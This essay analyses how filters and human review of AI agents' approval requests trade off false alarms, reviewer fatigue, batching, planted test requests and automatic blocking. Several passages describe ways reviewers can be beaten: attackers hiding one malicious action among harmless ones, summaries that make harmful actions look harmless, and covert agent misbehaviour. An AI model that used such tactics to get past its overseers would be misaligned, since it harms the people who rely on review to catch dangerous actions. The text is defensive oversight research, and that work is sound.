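Under matching, the last two filters do equally well. The stricter one misses one more harmful action in every 1,000, but people examine more of what it sends. With the jump, the filter that catches 90% is clearly better, because its PPV is just high enough for people to examine nearly everything it sends.

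The three filters differ in both quality and threshold. The next table varies only the threshold, using the filter with the 0.2% false-alarm rate, whose d′ is about 4.2. The last column adds a quick check and assumes that people then examine 95% of requests at any PPV above 0.1.

| Share of harmful actions caught | Requests | PPV | Stopped, matching | Stopped, with a jump | Stopped, quick check |
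|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 38 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| 95% | 11 | 0.45 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 0.69 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 4.5 | 0.90 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

If people match their response rate to the PPV, the best threshold is an intermediate one that catches about 80% of harmful actions. With the jump, the best threshold catches about 92% and keeps the PPV just above 0.6. With a quick check, the designer can use a much more sensitive filter, provided the PPV stays within the range the experiments covered.

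The jump also makes the choice risky. Raising the share caught from 92% to 95% would push the PPV below 0.6, so people would no longer examine most requests and would stop only half as many harmful actions. Nobody knows exactly where the jump would come for requests, and the experiment only places it between 0.5 and 0.7.

A change of agent could have the same effect. If the false-alarm rate tripled, as it did in *CURA*, the PPV of the filter that catches 90% would drop to 0.43, and users would stop 1.9 harmful actions instead of 4.3. At the setting that catches 80%, the PPV would fall only to 0.75, and users would still stop 3.8. The 80% setting therefore seems reasonable for the margin it provides, even though users would stop 0.5 fewer harmful actions per 1,000 in normal conditions.

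### Why the best threshold lies in between

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a detector and its operator as one system in which each receives noisy, partly overlapping evidence. When the detector sounds, the operator can analyse the data and confirm or reject the alarm. Engineers usually choose the threshold that gives the detector the best balance of hits and false alarms, but Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold is not the best for the pair. They concluded that engineers could gain a lot by taking the operator's workload into account. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the analysis also showed that a person with a detector may do better than a person alone only when the detector's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

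The number of requests matters because each one leaves less time for the others. Suppose a developer is willing to spend five minutes on requests while an agent takes its 1,000 actions. The developer would have 0.3 seconds per request if the agent asks about every action, 21 seconds with the 1% filter and 46 seconds with the 0.2% filter. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers typically took 39 seconds when a request came with exact details and a log of earlier steps, so only the 0.2% filter would leave time for that much reading.

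*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) examines what happens when users stop complying with warnings. It estimates that running to the hill cost the villagers in the fable about $60 in lost work, while losing three sheep would cost $600. If the villagers always responded, the boy would therefore be right to shout whenever the chance of a wolf was above 10%, even if up to 90% of his warnings were false. The calculation changes because the villagers stop responding after too many false alarms.

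In the simplest version of the model, forecasts of every probability from 0 to 1 are equally common, and forecasters warn whenever the probability exceeds a threshold w. A share q of users then protect themselves. If protection costs almost nothing, the share of the maximum possible loss that warnings prevent is

q × (1 − w²) / 2

If compliance (q) stays the same whatever the warning threshold (w), forecasters should set w close to zero. Roulston and Smith instead let q equal w, so that people comply less when warnings are issued at lower probabilities. The formula becomes w(1 − w²)/2, which is zero when w is 0 or 1 and highest when w is 1/√3, or about 0.58. At that threshold, about 21% of warnings are false. The UK's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather, although the costs alone would justify a much lower one.

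The best probability threshold for issuing a warning depends heavily on how tolerant people are of false alarms. Roulston and Smith put it at about 30% for fairly compliant users when protection costs 1% of the possible loss. Using this threshold instead of warning at every probability above 1% more than halves the average cost.

However, raising the threshold saved less than 5% when high-probability forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant of false alarms. Those users respond only to near-certain warnings, which such a system can seldom give. A weak filter for agents would have the same problem. If the Berlin detector (d′ = 1.09) screened the 1,000 actions, users who match their response rate to its reliability would stop, on average, fewer than 0.05 of the five harmful ones at any threshold. The designer would need a better detector or a quick way for users to check requests.

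The number of requests could matter even if the PPV stayed high. In Turan's simulation, a reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent all 125 actions for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, the lowest share in the simulation. About two thirds of the actions were dangerous by Turan's own labels, so the reviewer failed because of overload, not because most requests were false. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which no experiment has measured in people.

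### Sending fewer requests

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend deciding in advance what an agent may do without asking. They also suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and shows the user all its changes together. If five actions in 1,000 are harmful, reviewing them in batches of 20 reduces 1,000 requests to 50, of which about five contain a harmful action. This raises the PPV from 0.005 to roughly 0.1.

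Each batch takes longer to check, though, and a harmful change is easier to overlook among 19 harmless ones. The review also comes after the agent has acted, which is too late to stop an e-mail or save a database that has no backup. Batches therefore suit work that the user can undo.

The main objection to a filter is that nobody sees what it misses. In the example, the filter that catches 90% leaves one harmful action among about 2,000 unflagged ones, so finding it by hand would take a great deal of reading. But asking about every action doesn't protect people from the harmful ones either if they approve requests without reading them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which sending only selected cases to a person caught about 15% more covert misbehaviour than reviewing everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It warns that the gain comes from a single test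 and might disappear at another threshold. It also argues that the number of reviews people can handle should help determine the threshold.

Sending fewer requests also makes it harder for an attacker to wear a reviewer down. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the reviewer caught every attack until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

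### Making requests quick to verify

In the example, a quick check gives the largest gain, raising the number of harmful actions stopped by the most sensitive filter from 0.6 to 4.7. The Berlin check took eight seconds, or 14 in its longer version, and always gave a definite answer. Few approval requests give the user a definite answer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that they show the command but not what it would do to the user's files. A list of the files the command would change or delete would be closer to the picture the students saw.

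However, a person or program has to produce the list and may get it wrong. An agent that has misunderstood its task could sincerely describe a harmful action as harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries. It is safer for a separate program to work out the effects, for example by running the command on a copy of the files, but even that cannot reveal everything a script might do once it connects to the internet.

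### Stating the likelihood

A filter could label its requests "probably harmful" or "possibly harmful", as a likelihood alarm does. In most experiments, such levels reduced needless responses more than misses, and the example suggests a similar limit for approval requests. Suppose the upper level contains what the filter flags at its 80% setting, with a PPV of 0.9, and the lower level contains what it adds at 99%. The lower level would have one harmful action and about 33 harmless ones, a PPV of 0.03, so users who match their response rate to the PPV would almost never examine its requests.

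The lower level is useful only if people can check its requests very quickly. Even then it may not be, because nobody in the Berlin experiments faced a PPV that low. The labels can also become wrong when the agent's work changes. Roulston and Smith still prefer stated probabilities for weather forecasts, because each user can then apply their own costs. Forecasters who issue a plain warning have to guess those costs and how many false alarms people will accept.

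### Planting test requests

Airports regularly test their security staff with a system called threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar for people who oversee agents. An organisation would plant known errors, and a reviewer who missed them would get a break, different work or more training.

The airport evidence suggests that such tests measure how well people detect real threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The images appeared in 2.9% of bags. Screeners who found more of them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real weapons or bombs through. A screener one standard deviation above the average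 on the test images had nearly 1.5 times the average screener's odds of passing a covert test, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 85% rather than 79%.

Planted targets can also improve detection directly. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 32 people searched for rare letters and found 68% of them. With extra targets mixed in, they found 76% of the original ones. Further tests suggested that the extra targets helped because they made targets seem more common, not just because people got feedback on them. By the same reasoning, adding ten planted requests to those from the 1% filter would raise the share of requests worth refusing from 0.31 to 0.59. Users who match would then stop 2.7 harmful actions instead of 1.4, but they would be interrupted ten more times.

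The benefit may be narrow, however. In another of the experiments, people searched for two letters but only one was planted, and they got no better at finding the other. Planted deletions might therefore do little to help people notice a leak of private data.

Tests can also be unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged that 24% of a sample of test images had visible flaws. Buser and colleagues add that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no test image. Mitchell and colleagues warn that planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, and that a score stops being informative once people work to improve the score itself.

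Judging individuals fairly would also take a long time. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 test images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person, and reaching that took between 159 and 324 images. If 3% of requests were planted tests and a filter sent 14 requests per 1,000 actions, a user would see 100 tests only after more than 200,000 actions. Planted tests are probably better used to measure many users together, because an organisation could pool 100 tests much sooner and estimate the users' overall catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

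### Blocking automatically or prescribing the response

For alarms that nobody can check, Manzey and colleagues recommend automating the response when the PPV is above 0.5. Operators would respond to nearly all such alarms anyway, so involving them adds little. In the example, a system that blocked everything flagged by the 0.2% filter would stop 4.5 harmful actions and two harmless ones. Users who blocked flagged actions at a rate equal to the PPV would stop only 3.1 harmful actions.

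The limit of 0.5 assumes that blocking a harmless action is as bad as allowing a harmful one. A needless block often hinders an agent only slightly, so automatic blocking may make sense at much lower PPVs. Blocking everything flagged by the 1% filter would stop the same 4.5 harmful actions and about 10 harmless ones.

But a wrong block can also do harm, for instance if it stops an agent from shutting down a server that is leaking data. Automation also removes the person who might notice that the filter has become less accurate. Having someone review a sample of the blocks later would reduce that risk without delaying the agent. There is less reason to automate the decision if people can check requests quickly and reliably, and Manzey and colleagues did not intend their advice for that case.

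When the PPV is low and a miss would be very serious, they prefer requiring operators to respond, as airline pilots must to collision warnings. If the operator also can't count on silence to mean safety, they advise checking the raw data repeatedly. For agents, a company could require staff to always refuse certain actions, or to get a second person's approval.

An order to read approval requests carefully is hard to enforce, because a user who clicks "approve" without reading looks the same as one who has read every word. A pilot who ignores an instruction to climb, by contrast, leaves a visible record. The required response therefore needs to be something others can see, such as typing the name of the database the agent wants to delete. Even this can become a habit if nearly every request is harmless.

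Some companies enforce the rule in software instead. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as e-mail, and refuses high-risk tasks. Anthropic has designed Claude Code's classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. Users who want to do this must run the command themselves or leave the automatic mode. Users who leave that mode for one action also lose the classifier's protection for later actions.
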